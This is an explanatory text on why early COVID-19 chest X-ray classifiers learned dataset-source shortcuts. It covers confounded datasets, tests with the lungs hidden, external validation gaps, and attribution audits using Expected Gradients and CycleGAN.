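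Training and test sets can also overlap when one patient has several radiographs, even if no image is duplicated. The 288 COVID-19 images in *Early Screening of SARS-CoV-2* came from only 62 patients, an average of 4.6 each. A random split by image would put most of these patients in both sets. COVID-Net's code avoided this by assigning all of a patient's images to the same set.

### What the classifiers reportedly achieved

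Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, summarised the test designs of several early papers. Among them were studies by Narin and colleagues, by Apostolopoulos and Mpesiana, and by Castiglioni and colleagues, as well as an earlier version of COVID-Net:

| Study | Images | Test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narin and colleagues | 50 COVID-19 (Cohen), 50 healthy (Kaggle children) | 5-fold cross-validation | 98% accuracy |
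| Apostolopoulos and Mpesiana | 224 COVID-19, 700 pneumonia, 504 healthy, from several sources | 10-fold cross-validation | 93.48% accuracy |
| COVID-Net, earlier version | merged public sources | 31 COVID-19, 100 pneumonia and 100 healthy images, from held-out patients | 92% accuracy |
| Castiglioni and colleagues | 250 COVID-19 and 250 healthy for training, from their own private dataset | 74 positive and 36 negative images, kept separate | AUC 0.80 |

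In 5-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the images into five parts, train a model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. This makes good use of a small dataset, but every part contains images from the same sources, so the model is never tested on images from other sources.

Narin and colleagues reported 98% accuracy, or about two mistakes in 100 images. A rule that distinguished adults from small children would probably have made none, and would have done just as well on 10,000 images from the same two collections.

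The lowest result in the table comes from the only study in which the researchers collected images of both classes themselves. Maguolo and Nanni point out that this design prevents a network from succeeding by recognising which public dataset an image came from. The gap between an AUC of 0.80 and an accuracy of 98% is in the expected direction, but it doesn't give the exact size of the shortcut because the measures and the patients differed. Tartaglione and colleagues, who also collected their own images, found AUCs between chance level and 0.97 depending on which datasets they used for training and testing.

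### When the source determines the label

Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues describe a dataset as completely confounded when its COVID-19 images and its controls come from separate collections. DeGrave and colleagues call the problem "near worst-case confounding".

Suppose collection A has 500 images, all with COVID-19, and collection B has 500, all without it. The usual way to adjust for a confounder, in this case the image source, is to hold it constant by comparing infected and uninfected patients within each collection. That is impossible here because neither collection contains both groups. The labels for "has COVID-19" and "comes from A" are identical on all 1,000 images, so a network gets the same loss whether it learns to recognise the disease or the source.

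It might seem that one could solve this by removing all information about the source and training on what is left. But if the source determines the label, that removes the label too. Let $S$ be the source, let $Y$ be the diagnosis, and let $Z$ be whatever remains of the image after the removal. Perfect removal means that $Z$ has the same distribution in every source, so $P(Z \mid S=s) = P(Z)$. Each source has only one diagnosis, so the distribution of $Z$ among patients with diagnosis $y$ is

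$$P(Z \mid Y=y) = \sum_{s \text{ with diagnosis } y} P(Z \mid S=s)\,P(S=s \mid Y=y) = P(Z)$$

If $Z$ contains no information about an image's source, its distribution is the same for infected and uninfected patients, so any classifier that sees only $Z$ has an AUC of 0.5. Removing the source information also means removing the lung opacities, because in this dataset they too indicate that an image probably comes from A. Any classifier that does better than chance on such data has therefore kept some information about the source, whether the opacities or the style of a marker.

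Researchers can remove particular cues, such as by blacking out the markers, but they need information from outside the dataset to know which cues are not part of the disease. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues knew of no training method that solves complete confounding, as when all the COVID-19 patients are adults and all the controls are children.

When diagnosis and image source are completely confounded, a particular network may or may not have used the source, and its internal test score would look the same either way.

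A comparison is fairer when at least one source in the data has both classes. Cohen and colleagues tried this within their own collection, training a classifier to tell COVID-19 from other lung infections. They used a network trained on 88,079 pre-pandemic images and fitted a simple classifier to its outputs. They tested it on images from a continent left out of training, so that it couldn't benefit from regional differences, and no research group or image source appeared in both training and testing. The best version had an average AUC of 0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.12 across the test regions. Several others scored about 0.50.

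This was a much harder task than separating sick adults from healthy children. The experiment also had only 27 images without COVID-19 and 128 with it, so it can't show that radiographs contain no usable signal. But many scores above 90% came from classifiers whose COVID-19 images were from this same collection, and when the negative images came from it too, performance was little better than guessing.

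### Why training settles on the easier cue

When the disease and the image source both predict the label, a network tends to rely on whichever is easier to learn. Networks trained by gradual adjustment usually fit simple patterns before complicated ones, and sometimes never learn the complicated ones, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. The source can be easier to learn because a border or a particular grey level may look much the same on every image from it, while COVID-19 opacities vary in place, size and density, and some infected patients have none.

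The following is an invented illustration, not a measurement from any study. Suppose each image has only two cues. The average value of the disease cue is 1 standard deviation higher in infected patients than in uninfected ones. The average value of the marker is 4 standard deviations higher in infected patients at the training hospitals. Within each class, both cues vary independently with a variance of 1. The best linear rule then weights each cue by how far it separates the classes:

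$$\text{score} = 1 \times \text{disease cue} + 4 \times \text{marker}$$

The average score of infected patients is higher by $1 \times 1 + 4 \times 4 = 17$, and within each class the score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2+4^2} = \sqrt{17}$, or about 4.1. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the average scores and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

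where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because the AUC compares two patients, each with their own random variation. The same rule gives very different results at different hospitals:

| Marker at the test hospital | $\Delta$ | $\sigma$ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 17 | 4.1 | 0.998 |
| Varies as before, but unrelated to the disease | 1 | 4.1 | 0.57 |
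| Reversed, so that uninfected patients have the higher values | −15 | 4.1 | 0.005 |
| Identical on every image | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |

The disease cue alone would have an AUC of 0.76 at all these hospitals. In the second row, the rule still uses that cue, but the marker's random variation, multiplied by 4, outweighs it. When the marker is the same on every image, it adds the same amount to every score, so the ranking depends only on the disease cue. The network that Palepu and Beam trained on stamped radiographs behaved much the same way.

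On the internal test, the marker alone would have an AUC of 0.9977, and adding the disease cue would raise it only to 0.9982. A team comparing validation scores would see almost no difference between the two rules and hardly any sign that the marker dominates.

The example so far describes the best possible rule, but a network learns its rule step by step. With the loss function that classifiers such as CheXNet use (leaving out the class weights), each image pushes a cue's weight by an amount proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network currently assigns to the correct label. At the start, $p$ is about 0.5 for every image. Suppose the network has learned the marker's weight of 4 but nothing yet about the disease cue. The average of $1-p$ is then about 0.034, so the push towards using the disease cue is only 7% as strong as at the start.

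Once the network gets most images right with one cue, there is little error left from which to learn another, an effect called gradient starvation. In this simple example, the network would still learn the correct weight for the disease cue given enough images and training time. But in practice, developers often stop training when the validation score no longer improves, and in 2020 they had only a few hundred positive images. If the source always predicts the label, the loss can approach zero even if the network never learns about the lungs.

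Training images that don't fit the shortcut help a great deal. In Palepu and Beam's experiment, some images had the wrong symbol or none, and the network could reduce its errors on them only by learning the actual findings. A training set that takes its infected patients from one collection and its uninfected patients from another has no such images.

### How common the problem was

*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed papers and preprints from 1 January to 3 October 2020 that used machine learning to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course from chest radiographs or CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images). The search found 2,212 papers, of which 415 remained after the reviewers screened titles and abstracts, 320 after they read the full texts, and 62 after they checked quality. They judged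 none of the models fit for clinical use.

The University of Cambridge, which led the review, announced that none of more than 300 models was suitable. That larger number seems to refer to the 320 papers, most of which failed the quality check and were not assessed in detail. The announcement also listed "Frankenstein datasets" among the faults. *Frankenstein datasets, other flaws hamper COVID-19 AI studies*, a trade-press report from AuntMinnie, defines these as datasets assembled from others and given a new identity, which fits COVIDx and the Kaggle radiography database.

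Wynants and colleagues published a review of COVID-19 prediction models in the *BMJ* and updated it as new studies appeared. According to Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues, the 2020 version rated every model it evaluated at high risk of bias and recommended none for use in practice. For the imaging models, the main reasons were that papers didn't explain how they had chosen their controls or which patients had been imaged, and that they described the labelling of images poorly. A high risk of bias means that a study's design could have inflated its results, but the rating doesn't measure how much a network relied on a shortcut.

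Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues found 112 COVID-19 radiograph datasets through a dataset search engine and 64 through a search of papers, with some overlap. They excluded collections of published cases, mixtures of other datasets, and datasets that lacked basic information about patients. Only nine remained, and three of them had no clear account of how patients had been selected.

They also checked which datasets 201 peer-reviewed papers had used. Cohen's collection appeared in 68% of them, and about a third used a combined dataset such as COVIDx. About 60% used images from before the pandemic, most often as extra controls but sometimes only for pretraining. The nine better-documented datasets were rarely used, partly because most were new. Only ActualMed appeared in more than two papers, and it had the poorest documentation of the nine.

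## Tests with the lungs hidden and at new hospitals

An internal test score can't always show whether a network uses the lungs or recognises which collection an image came from. Researchers can investigate this without looking inside the network by changing the images they give it. They can hide the lungs, so that any success must come from the rest of the image, or test the network on images from hospitals absent from training, where cues tied to the training sources may stop working.

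### Naming the source from the edge of the picture

Maguolo and Nanni hid the lungs in images from four collections: Cohen's web images (144 frontal radiographs at the time), the NIH collection, CheXpert and the Guangzhou set of children's radiographs. They resized each image so that its shorter side measured 360 pixels, then put a black square over the centre. The largest square was 300 pixels wide, which leaves a 30-pixel border on a square image. Some lung may still show in the border, but the square covers most of it.

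They then trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, to name the collection each image came from. As far as the records allowed, they kept all of one doctor's uploads together when they divided Cohen's images for testing, so that the network couldn't succeed by recognising a contributor from the training set. In a second version, they used a smaller square but evened out the contrast and trimmed the images, in case the network was relying on brightness or on the shape of the frame. These are the AUCs for telling Cohen's images from each of the others, with a third experiment in the last column:

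| Compared with Cohen's images | Naming the source, 300-pixel square | Naming the source, contrast and shape adjusted | Recognising Cohen's images, other collection absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.928 | 0.921 | 0.68 |
| CheXpert | 0.987 | 0.957 | 0.62 |
| Guangzhou children | 0.993 | 0.974 | 0.36 to 0.42 |

Narin and colleagues got their 98% accuracy on the pairing in the bottom row, Cohen's images and the Guangzhou children's radiographs. A classifier that sees only the edge of each image can reach an AUC of 0.993 on that pairing.

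With the 300-pixel square, the network assigned only 88 of Cohen's 144 images to the right collection. The AUCs are still high because it seldom mistook an image from elsewhere for one of Cohen's.

Maguolo and Nanni propose that every study using Cohen's collection should also report a source-recognition baseline, which is a network's score at identifying the source dataset from images with the lungs hidden. The baseline needs no new patients and provides a comparison for the classifier's own score. A classifier's AUC of 0.99 would suggest that it uses the lungs if the baseline were 0.55, but not if the baseline were also 0.99.

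In the third experiment, Maguolo and Nanni tried a design that might be fairer. They trained the network to separate Cohen's images from two of the other collections, then tested it on the third. The centre of each image was still black, so a fair design would have given an AUC of about 0.5. The AUCs of 0.68 and 0.62 are much closer to that than 0.99 is, but they suggest the network could still use some information about the source. The AUC for the Guangzhou children is below 0.5, and Maguolo and Nanni have a plausible explanation. Cohen's images came from doctors all over the world and had no common look, so the network learned the look of the negative collections instead and labelled nearly everything else COVID-19, including the children's images, which looked like neither of the negative collections used in training.

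### COVID-Net's benchmark without lungs

Sadre, Sundaram and colleagues (2021), in *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening*, applied the same idea to COVIDx, the benchmark behind COVID-Net. They used a separate network to outline the lungs and made several versions of the dataset. One kept only the lungs, another blacked them out along their outline, and another blacked out a rectangle around them, because a lung-shaped hole still shows the shape of the lungs. They then trained five networks afresh on each version, including two COVID-Net designs. These are the accuracies for sorting images into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal, where guessing would give about 0.33:

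| Network | Full image | Lungs only | Lungs removed | Rectangle removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDNet-CXR3-A | 0.910 | 0.890 | 0.903 | 0.847 |
| COVIDNet-CXR4-A | 0.913 | 0.903 | 0.913 | 0.863 |
| AlexNet | 0.917 | 0.887 | 0.873 | 0.817 |
| VGG-11 | 0.930 | 0.920 | 0.910 | 0.893 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.933 | 0.917 | 0.927 | 0.897 |

COVIDNet-CXR4-A did exactly as well with the lungs hidden as with the full image. With the whole rectangle hidden, it detected 92% of the COVID-19 images, compared with 89% on the full images, and its accuracy fell only on the other two classes.

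With a black rectangle over the lungs, the retrained COVID-Net still recognised 83% of the pneumonia images and 84% of the normal ones. Those two classes came mostly from one source, so telling them apart had seemed the part of the task most likely to depend on the lungs. Something outside the lungs separates these patients too, perhaps their positioning.

Both experiments show that a shortcut was available in the data, but not that any published model used it. A network trained on images with the lungs hidden has to learn from whatever remains, while one trained on full images could use the lungs, the border or a mixture. Sadre and colleagues also had to retrain COVID-Net from scratch because its makers had built it with proprietary software, so they tested the design and the dataset rather than the finished model.

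Hiding the lungs only when testing a finished model might lower its score simply because a radiograph with a black rectangle in the middle is unlike any it was trained on.

High accuracy in the "lungs only" column doesn't prove that a network detects disease, because the lung region can also contain traces of the scanner and the image processing.

### An AUC that looked too good

Testing at new hospitals can show that a trained model relies on features that don't carry over. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran such tests after trying to build a cleaner dataset. Some of them had trained an earlier classifier on web images and come to doubt the data. This time they collected 655 COVID-19 images from hospitals in Spain, Germany and Arkansas, and 1,069 pre-pandemic pneumonia images from the NIH, CheXpert and the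 Spanish collection PadChest. They excluded images of children and images copied from journals. They also cropped each image to a box around the lungs, which removed most of the letters and arrows in the corners.

The preprint *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) reports that, with all the sources mixed, its best network classified 98.1% of held-out images correctly and had an AUC of 0.997. It calls this result "suspiciously high", given how hard expert radiologists find the task, and compares the network to a radiologist who goes by the year of each X-ray instead of the image.

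They then trained new networks with just one source per class and tested them on the remaining sources:

| COVID-19 source in training | Pneumonia source in training | AUC, same sources | AUC, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannover, Germany | NIH, United States | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Valencia region, Spain | PadChest, Spain | 0.96 | 0.63 |

The perfect score comes from 30 images, 10 with COVID-19 and 20 with pneumonia, so it isn't precise. The AUC of 0.38 on new sources comes from 947 images and is more surprising. It means that when a patient with COVID-19 was paired with one who had ordinary pneumonia, the pneumonia patient got the higher COVID-19 score in 62% of pairs. If the two groups had tended to get the same scores, the expected AUC would be 0.5, and 0.38 is about six standard errors below that.

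An AUC well below 0.5 suggests that a cue is reversed at the new hospitals, like the marker in the invented example. This happened with two of the new sources, where the network labelled 88% of CheXpert's pneumonia images as COVID-19 but only 51% of the Spanish COVID-19 images. Those rates give an AUC of 0.315 by the earlier formula for a rule with only two scores.

The reversed cue could also be inside the lungs. Suppose the Hannover patients were sicker than the NIH patients, and the network had learned only to measure how much of the lung was pale. It would use the lungs without detecting COVID-19, and its ranking would also reverse if CheXpert's pneumonia patients were sicker than the Spanish COVID-19 patients.

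For the second training set, Ben Ahmed and colleagues chose two collections from the same regional health system, both prepared in the same way by the same team. They hoped this would leave the network little to learn except the disease. The gap shrank but remained large. One likely reason is that PadChest's images came from a single hospital in Alicante, whereas the COVID-19 images came from 11 hospitals in the region during the first months of the pandemic.

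Cropping the images to the lungs didn't prevent the gap in either case. This fits the earlier finding by Zech and colleagues that most regions of a radiograph, not only the corners, can be used to identify the hospital it came from.

In *Generalizability of CNN on Predicting COVID-19 from Chest X-ray Images*, Freire, Leão and colleagues masked out everything except the lungs instead of cropping. Their three networks classified between 91% and 94% of full images correctly when the team mixed the sources, but did much worse on new sources, with or without the mask. The software often outlined the lungs wrongly, which weakens this as evidence against masking. Some drop in accuracy was also likely regardless of masking, because one of the two external tests switched from adult controls in training to the Guangzhou children in testing, and the other did the reverse.

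Ben Ahmed and colleagues also tried to fix the network trained on Hannover and NIH images by briefly training it further on 80 COVID-19 images from Spain and 80 pneumonia images from CheXpert. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 98% on the Spanish images and from 12% to 94% on the CheXpert images. They suggest that the extra images may have helped the network ignore source-related cues, but add that nobody has shown that it learned medically relevant features. Their doubt seems justified, because each new source again supplied only one diagnosis, and a network that had merely learned to recognise two more sources would improve just as much.

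### Released models on other people's patients

Outside researchers have also tested publicly available models. One test used radiographs of 129 patients from a hospital in Lima, Peru, of whom 22 had a positive RT-PCR result. COVID-Net had an AUC of 0.666. A related model for grading severity, COVIDNet-S-GEO, had 0.75, and CheXNet had 0.778. With so few infected patients, the differences could be chance, but CheXNet did at least as well as COVID-Net even though it was trained years before the pandemic. COVID-Net missed 9 of the 22 infected patients, and its reported accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged about a third of the others.

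The hospital used scanners from two manufacturers, and COVID-Net had an AUC of 0.735 on images from one and 0.598 on images from the other. In the published abstract, the higher figure is for Philips and the lower for Agfa, but according to the main text, COVID-Net did well on Agfa images and poorly on Philips ones. Each group contains only a handful of infected patients, but the difference may mean that a model's performance can depend on which machine took the image.

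A much larger test is that of Pedrosa, Aresta and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing clinical applicability of COVID-19 detection in chest radiography with deep learning*. They trained a network on 284,793 images merged from public sources, in the manner of the early COVID-19 papers, and tested it on three other datasets. They also retrained it on each of those datasets in turn, and once on labels from radiologists who had reread 1,256 of the merged images. The figures are averages of their five rounds of cross-validation:

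| Test images | Trained on the merged set | Retrained on the test dataset | Retrained on radiologists' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged public set | 0.993 | | 0.931 |
| Valencia region, Spain | 0.644 | 0.984 | 0.678 |
| Granada, Spain | 0.792 | 0.830 | 0.824 |
| Vila Nova de Gaia, Portugal | 0.586 | 0.725 | 0.657 |

(The paper's abstract attaches the high and low ranges to the wrong tests.)

The network trained on the merged set fell from a nearly perfect score to barely better than guessing in Portugal. In the column for networks retrained on the test dataset, the only score above 0.9 is for the Valencian data, in which the infected and uninfected patients came from separate collections. In Granada and Vila Nova de Gaia, both groups came from the same hospital and had all taken an RT-PCR test, and the scores were 0.830 and 0.725. So even the internal scores were modest when a network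 could not separate the classes by recognising the collection.

### Other reasons for a fall

A generalization gap shows that some of what the network learned didn't carry over to the new hospital, but what failed to carry over wasn't necessarily a shortcut, because the new patients may be harder to diagnose.

Pedrosa and colleagues found that this effect can be large even between departments in Vila Nova de Gaia. Each department used its own machines, so they could score the departments separately. The network retrained on radiologists' labels had an AUC of about 0.58 on images from the emergency department and 0.79 on those from a scanner type used for inpatients and intensive care. Many infected people in an emergency department have few or no visible signs on their radiographs yet. The different scanners could account for some of the gap, but radiologists also detected fewer infections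 on the emergency images.

Radiologists are a useful control because they should also do worse on a new set of patients if it is harder. Two radiologists reread samples from all four datasets with the written markings blacked out, and sorted the images into indicative of COVID-19, undetermined and the rest. Pedrosa and colleagues conclude, mainly from the radiologists' precision and sensitivity, that the Portuguese images were the hardest. But precision falls when a disease is rarer, and only 68 of the 597 Portuguese images in the sample were positive, compared with 425 of the 1,256 from the merged set.

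The radiologists' false-alarm rates can be estimated from the published figures, and those rates give an AUC of roughly 0.68 on the merged set and 0.69 in Portugal. AUC doesn't depend on how common the disease is, so it can be compared across the two samples. The samples were difficult for different reasons, since the merged set contained many other lung diseases, but overall the radiologists did about equally well on both. Harder patients therefore can't explain most of the network's fall from 0.993 to 0.586.

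In Vila Nova de Gaia, retraining the network on local images raised the AUC from 0.586 to 0.725, so the radiographs contained usable information that the original network had missed. The retrained network may have learned shortcuts of its own, such as image features specific to the department's scanner, so its AUC may not reflect visible disease alone. In Granada, retraining raised the AUC only from 0.792 to 0.830, which suggests that the original network lost little by being trained elsewhere.

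Labelling rules can also differ between hospitals. Where radiology reports were available, Ben Ahmed and colleagues counted a patient as positive only if the report supported the test result, whereas Pedrosa and colleagues used RT-PCR alone. A network trained on the stricter labels will miss infected patients with clear lungs, and those misses count as errors under the looser labels. Researchers can rule this out by relabelling both test sets with the same rule. DeGrave and colleagues found a similar gap in their own audit and checked whether the form of the labels caused it by training networks on a single diagnosis instead of several at once. They also tried much simpler models, in case large networks were especially prone to learning confounders. Neither change reduced the gap.

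Differences in equipment can cause a performance gap even if a network looks only at the lungs, because the same opacity may appear darker or lighter on another machine. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* compared images from two institutions and three manufacturers. A COVID-19 network generalized from one institution to the other when the devices had the same type of response function, the rule that turns X-ray exposure into pixel values, but not when the types differed. This failure is a technical fault that better image processing might correct, not evidence of a shortcut.

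In *Detection of COVID-19 from Chest X-ray Images Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a network's accuracy fell from 96.1% to 79% when the COVID-19 test images came from local hospitals while the normal ones still came from the public dataset. The network still classified most of the normal images correctly, and nearly all the new errors were missed infections. It may have learned to recognise the source of its positive images, but milder disease in the local patients would produce the same pattern, so a study like this also needs local patients without COVID-19.

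Researchers can test a network at a new site and also test whether it can recognize where an image came from. In *Generalization Challenges in Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis Detection from Chest X-rays*, a network for telling drug-resistant from drug-sensitive tuberculosis had an AUC of 0.79 in cross-validation and 0.65 on images from a country absent from training. The same type of network could identify the country an X-ray came from. The two results together are stronger evidence of a shortcut than either alone, but neither identifies the cue.

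Ben Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few sources to be certain what caused their own gap. They suggest comparing X-rays of the same COVID-19 patient from two different sources. If the X-rays were taken a short time apart, the illness and the correct label would stay the same, so a large change in the network's score would have to come from how the images were made. A similar score on both X-rays would be less conclusive, because a shortcut that works at both hospitals would also leave the score unchanged.

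## Tracing COVID-19 predictions to markers and posture

Testing a network at a new hospital can show that it relied on a cue that didn't carry over, but can't identify the cue. In a 2020 audit, DeGrave and colleagues at the University of Washington tried to identify such cues. They rebuilt a typical COVID-19 classifier, used two methods to look for features that might drive its predictions, and then edited a few radiographs by hand to see whether the predictions changed. All the audit figures here come from the October 2020 version of the medRxiv preprint.

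The team audited networks of its own because other groups rarely released theirs. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave explains that researchers tend to publish directions for building a model, and that the same directions can produce many different models because training involves randomness. The team therefore designed a network representative of dozens of studies and audited hundreds of versions of it, each with small changes. It did not audit COVID-Net or any other particular published network.

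### Two datasets and two gaps

The team built two datasets, each from one large pre-pandemic collection and one smaller COVID-19 collection:

| Dataset | Collection | Images | Patients | COVID-19 images | AP images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ChestX-ray14 (NIH) | 112,120 | 30,805 | 0 | 40.0% |
| I | Cohen's web images | 408 | 262 | 312 | 26.0% |
| II | PadChest | 96,270 | 63,939 | 0 | 4.7% |
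| II | BIMCV-COVID-19+ | 1,596 | 1,015 | 1,596 | 58.1% |

Dataset I copies the design of the early COVID-19 papers. An image's source almost determines its label. Only 96 negative images came from Cohen's collection, so labeling every image from that collection positive would misclassify fewer than one in a thousand negatives.

Dataset II was meant to be fairer. Like Ben Ahmed and colleagues' second training set, it paired PadChest with BIMCV's COVID-19 images from the same region of Spain. But every BIMCV image is positive and every PadChest image is negative, so an image's source completely predicts its diagnosis.

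The networks had the same 121-layer design as CheXNet and the same pretraining on ImageNet. Each had 15 outputs, one for COVID-19 and one for each of the 14 findings in the NIH labels. The team trained each network for 30 passes through the data and kept the version with the highest AUC on validation images from the same collections.

DeGrave and colleagues repeated the training five times with different random splits, keeping each patient's images together. Networks trained on Dataset I had an average AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from that dataset and 0.76 on Dataset II. Networks trained on Dataset II averaged 0.995 on their own held-out images and 0.70 on Dataset I. Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the first drop removed 47% of the margin over guessing and the second removed 60%. The researchers had expected Dataset II, which came from Spain, to allow less shortcut learning, but the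 networks trained on it lost more performance on the other dataset.

The internal scores come from few infected patients. The team held back a tenth of Cohen's images and a twentieth of the BIMCV images for testing, which gives about 30 and 80 COVID-19 images per split, respectively. Still, the gaps between internal and external scores are far too large to be due to chance, since the external scores varied by only 0.04 to 0.05 (one standard deviation) between repetitions.

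### Other explanations for the gaps

The team considered three explanations for the gap between internal and external performance other than, or in addition to, shortcuts in the training data. One was the size of the network, so the team also tested two simpler models. These were AlexNet, trained from scratch, and a logistic regression, which used a single weighted sum of 1,024 features from a network trained only on ordinary photographs. Across both datasets, the simpler models had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.93 on internal tests and between 0.49 and 0.70 on external tests. In one case the gap was narrower than the large network's, from 0.75 to 0.57, but only because that model did badly on both tests.

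The test shows that choosing a smaller model wouldn't have fixed these classifiers. It doesn't refute the idea that large models are more vulnerable. As DeGrave and colleagues point out, the work behind that idea studied training that gives some images more weight than others, and the COVID-19 papers didn't use that method.

Networks with a single output did no better, which suggests that the label scheme was not the cause. The AUC fell from 0.990 to 0.74 for networks trained on Dataset I and from 0.998 to 0.62 for those trained on Dataset II.

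The last explanation, that the two datasets differ in what counts as positive, is the most serious. Most of the COVID-19 images in Dataset I came from publications, which tend to show cases with visible disease, while in Dataset II a positive laboratory test was enough for an image to be labelled COVID-19.

To check this, the team relabelled the BIMCV images, counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had also noted definite or possible signs of COVID-19. A network trained on Dataset II with these labels had an AUC of 0.973 internally and 0.74 on Dataset I, compared with 0.995 and 0.70 with the original labels. The rise in external AUC was smaller than its variation between repetitions, and most of the gap between internal and external AUC remained.

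However, the preprint reports this check only for training on Dataset II. The better-known fall, from 0.992 to 0.76, occurred in the opposite direction, when a network trained on patients with visible disease had to recognise infected patients in Valencia, some of whom may have had no visible disease. Some of that fall may therefore come from patients whose disease was harder to detect. Scoring the network on only the Valencian patients with visible disease would have tested this explanation where it is most plausible. DeGrave and colleagues call shortcuts the best explanation for the gaps, which seems right, but their checks don't show that shortcuts account for all of the lost performance.

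### How Expected Gradients works

The team then used Expected Gradients, which scores each pixel's contribution to a network's output, to make heatmaps of the cues. Unlike the heatmaps in the 2018 pneumonia study, these explained the disease classifiers themselves.

A simple measure of a pixel's importance is its gradient, which is how much the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. This measure fails when the output has already levelled off. Suppose a marker's brightness runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible), and the output climbs from −10 to 10 as the brightness rises from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. On an image with the fully visible marker, the gradient is 0, even though the marker raised the output from −10 to 10.

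Integrated Gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids this by starting from a reference image, such as a black one, and gradually blending it into the real image. For each pixel, it averages the gradient over all the blends and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change in brightness. In the example, the gradient is 40 over the first half of the blend and 0 over the second, so the average is 20. The brightness changes by 1, so the method attributes to the marker the full 20 points it added.

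A single reference causes its own trouble. If the reference is black, a black pixel in the real image doesn't change during the blend, so it always gets zero importance. On a chest radiograph that would affect the darkest parts of the lungs and the background. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, developed Expected Gradients at the same university to remove the need to choose one reference. Their method averages over many:

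$$\phi_i(x) = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\times\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the radiograph, $x_i$ is one of its pixels, $f$ is the network's output and $\phi_i$ is the importance of that pixel. The software draws a reference image $x'$ from a collection $D$ and a random number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, then blends the two images, giving the radiograph a weight of $\alpha$ and the reference a weight of $1-\alpha$. It computes the gradient of $f$ with respect to pixel $i$ at the blended image and multiplies it by $x_i - x'_i$. The average of this product over many draws is $\phi_i$. The importances of all the pixels add up to the output for $x$ minus the average output for the reference images, a property known as completeness.

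DeGrave and colleagues used the COVID-19-negative images from each network's training set as the reference images for their heatmaps. Each heatmap therefore shows why an image's score differs from that of a typical negative image. A dark, empty corner can be highlighted because the negative images usually have something there, such as a marker.

### What the heatmaps highlighted

The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, so the networks may have used signs of disease. But they also frequently highlighted laterality markers, which differed in style between the positive and negative collections. In Cohen's images, they highlighted arrows and other annotations from the journal figures that many of the images came from. They also highlighted the image edges, the shoulders, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. In one positive radiograph the bottom corners were highlighted most strongly,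 and in another only the diaphragm was highlighted.

Radiologists don't routinely look for COVID-19 in the diaphragm or the heart outline, and the team took these areas to reflect posture and projection. That is plausible, but the team inferred it from which areas the heatmap coloured, and the assumption that a region is an artefact because radiologists don't usually check it needs justification.

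The team also tested whether the highlighted pixels affected the network's output. In each of 100 radiographs that the network scored as negative, they replaced the 10% of pixels ranked most important with those at the same positions in an average COVID-19 image. As a control, they replaced a random 10% of pixels instead. DeGrave and colleagues' supplementary figure shows that replacing the highlighted pixels raised the COVID-19 score more, although a sentence in the accompanying note states the opposite, apparently by mistake. The maps also looked similar when the reference images came from the other dataset. Heatmaps in general are less dependable than they look, but these checks suggest that these ones found pixels that affected the networks' output.

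### Turning negative images positive

The second method was a CycleGAN, a pair of networks that learn to turn images from one collection into images that seem to come from another. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for tasks such as turning horses into zebras in photographs, where no one has matching photographs of the same scene with each animal. The radiographs were also unpaired, since no patient had both a negative image from the NIH and a positive image from Cohen's collection.

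Let $n$ be a real negative image and $c$ a real COVID-19 image. One network, $G$, turns negative images into positive-looking ones, and another, $F$, does the reverse. A third network, the discriminator $D$, tries to tell real COVID-19 images from those that $G$ makes. Their contest is the adversarial loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_c[\log D(c)] + \mathbb{E}_n[\log(1 - D(G(n)))]$$

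$D(c)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image $c$ is real. Training adjusts $D$ to make the loss large and $G$ to make it small, so $G$ gets better at producing images that pass for real positives. $F$ has its own discriminator and the same kind of loss.

The adversarial loss alone would allow $G$ to ignore its input. It could turn every patient into the same convincing COVID-19 image, or into an unrelated one. The cycle-consistency loss prevents this by requiring that a round trip restores the original:

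$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}_n\left[\lVert F(G(n)) - n\rVert_1\right] + \mathbb{E}_c\left[\lVert G(F(c)) - c\rVert_1\right]$$

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the pixels. This loss wouldn't be enough by itself either, since two networks that changed nothing would make it zero. Together, the two losses require $G$ to change what distinguishes the collections but keep enough of the patient's radiograph for $F$ to recover the original. Training took about a week for each dataset.

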